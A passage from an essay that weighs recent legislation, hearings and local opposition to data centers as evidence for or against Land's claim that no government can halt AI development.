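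Legislation gives evidence on both sides. The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July. The delay looks like a result of the competitive pressure on states that Land's argument depends on, but officials would also postpone rules that weren't ready. New York's law on frontier AI, however, takes effect in January 2027. Local opposition to data centers has had more direct success, but only at individual sites.

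In the first week of October, officials created new institutions and held hearings but set no limits on AI development. Gizmodo reported that Trump had named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", and KSAT, a Texas television station, covered a New York City Council hearing where people from the AI industry warned about its risks.

A government that doesn't want to slow AI down, and doesn't, is still steering, at least if its citizens agree, so all this doesn't prove that no one can stop the process. If most citizens want a slowdown and elections don't bring one, the steering strength of ordinary people is low, even though the government could act. Neither case is enough to support Land's account, which requires a government that tries to stop the process and can't. The clearest example would be a major country seriously trying to enforce a legal halt to training while the work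 carried on elsewhere at the same speed, but no major government has tried such a halt.
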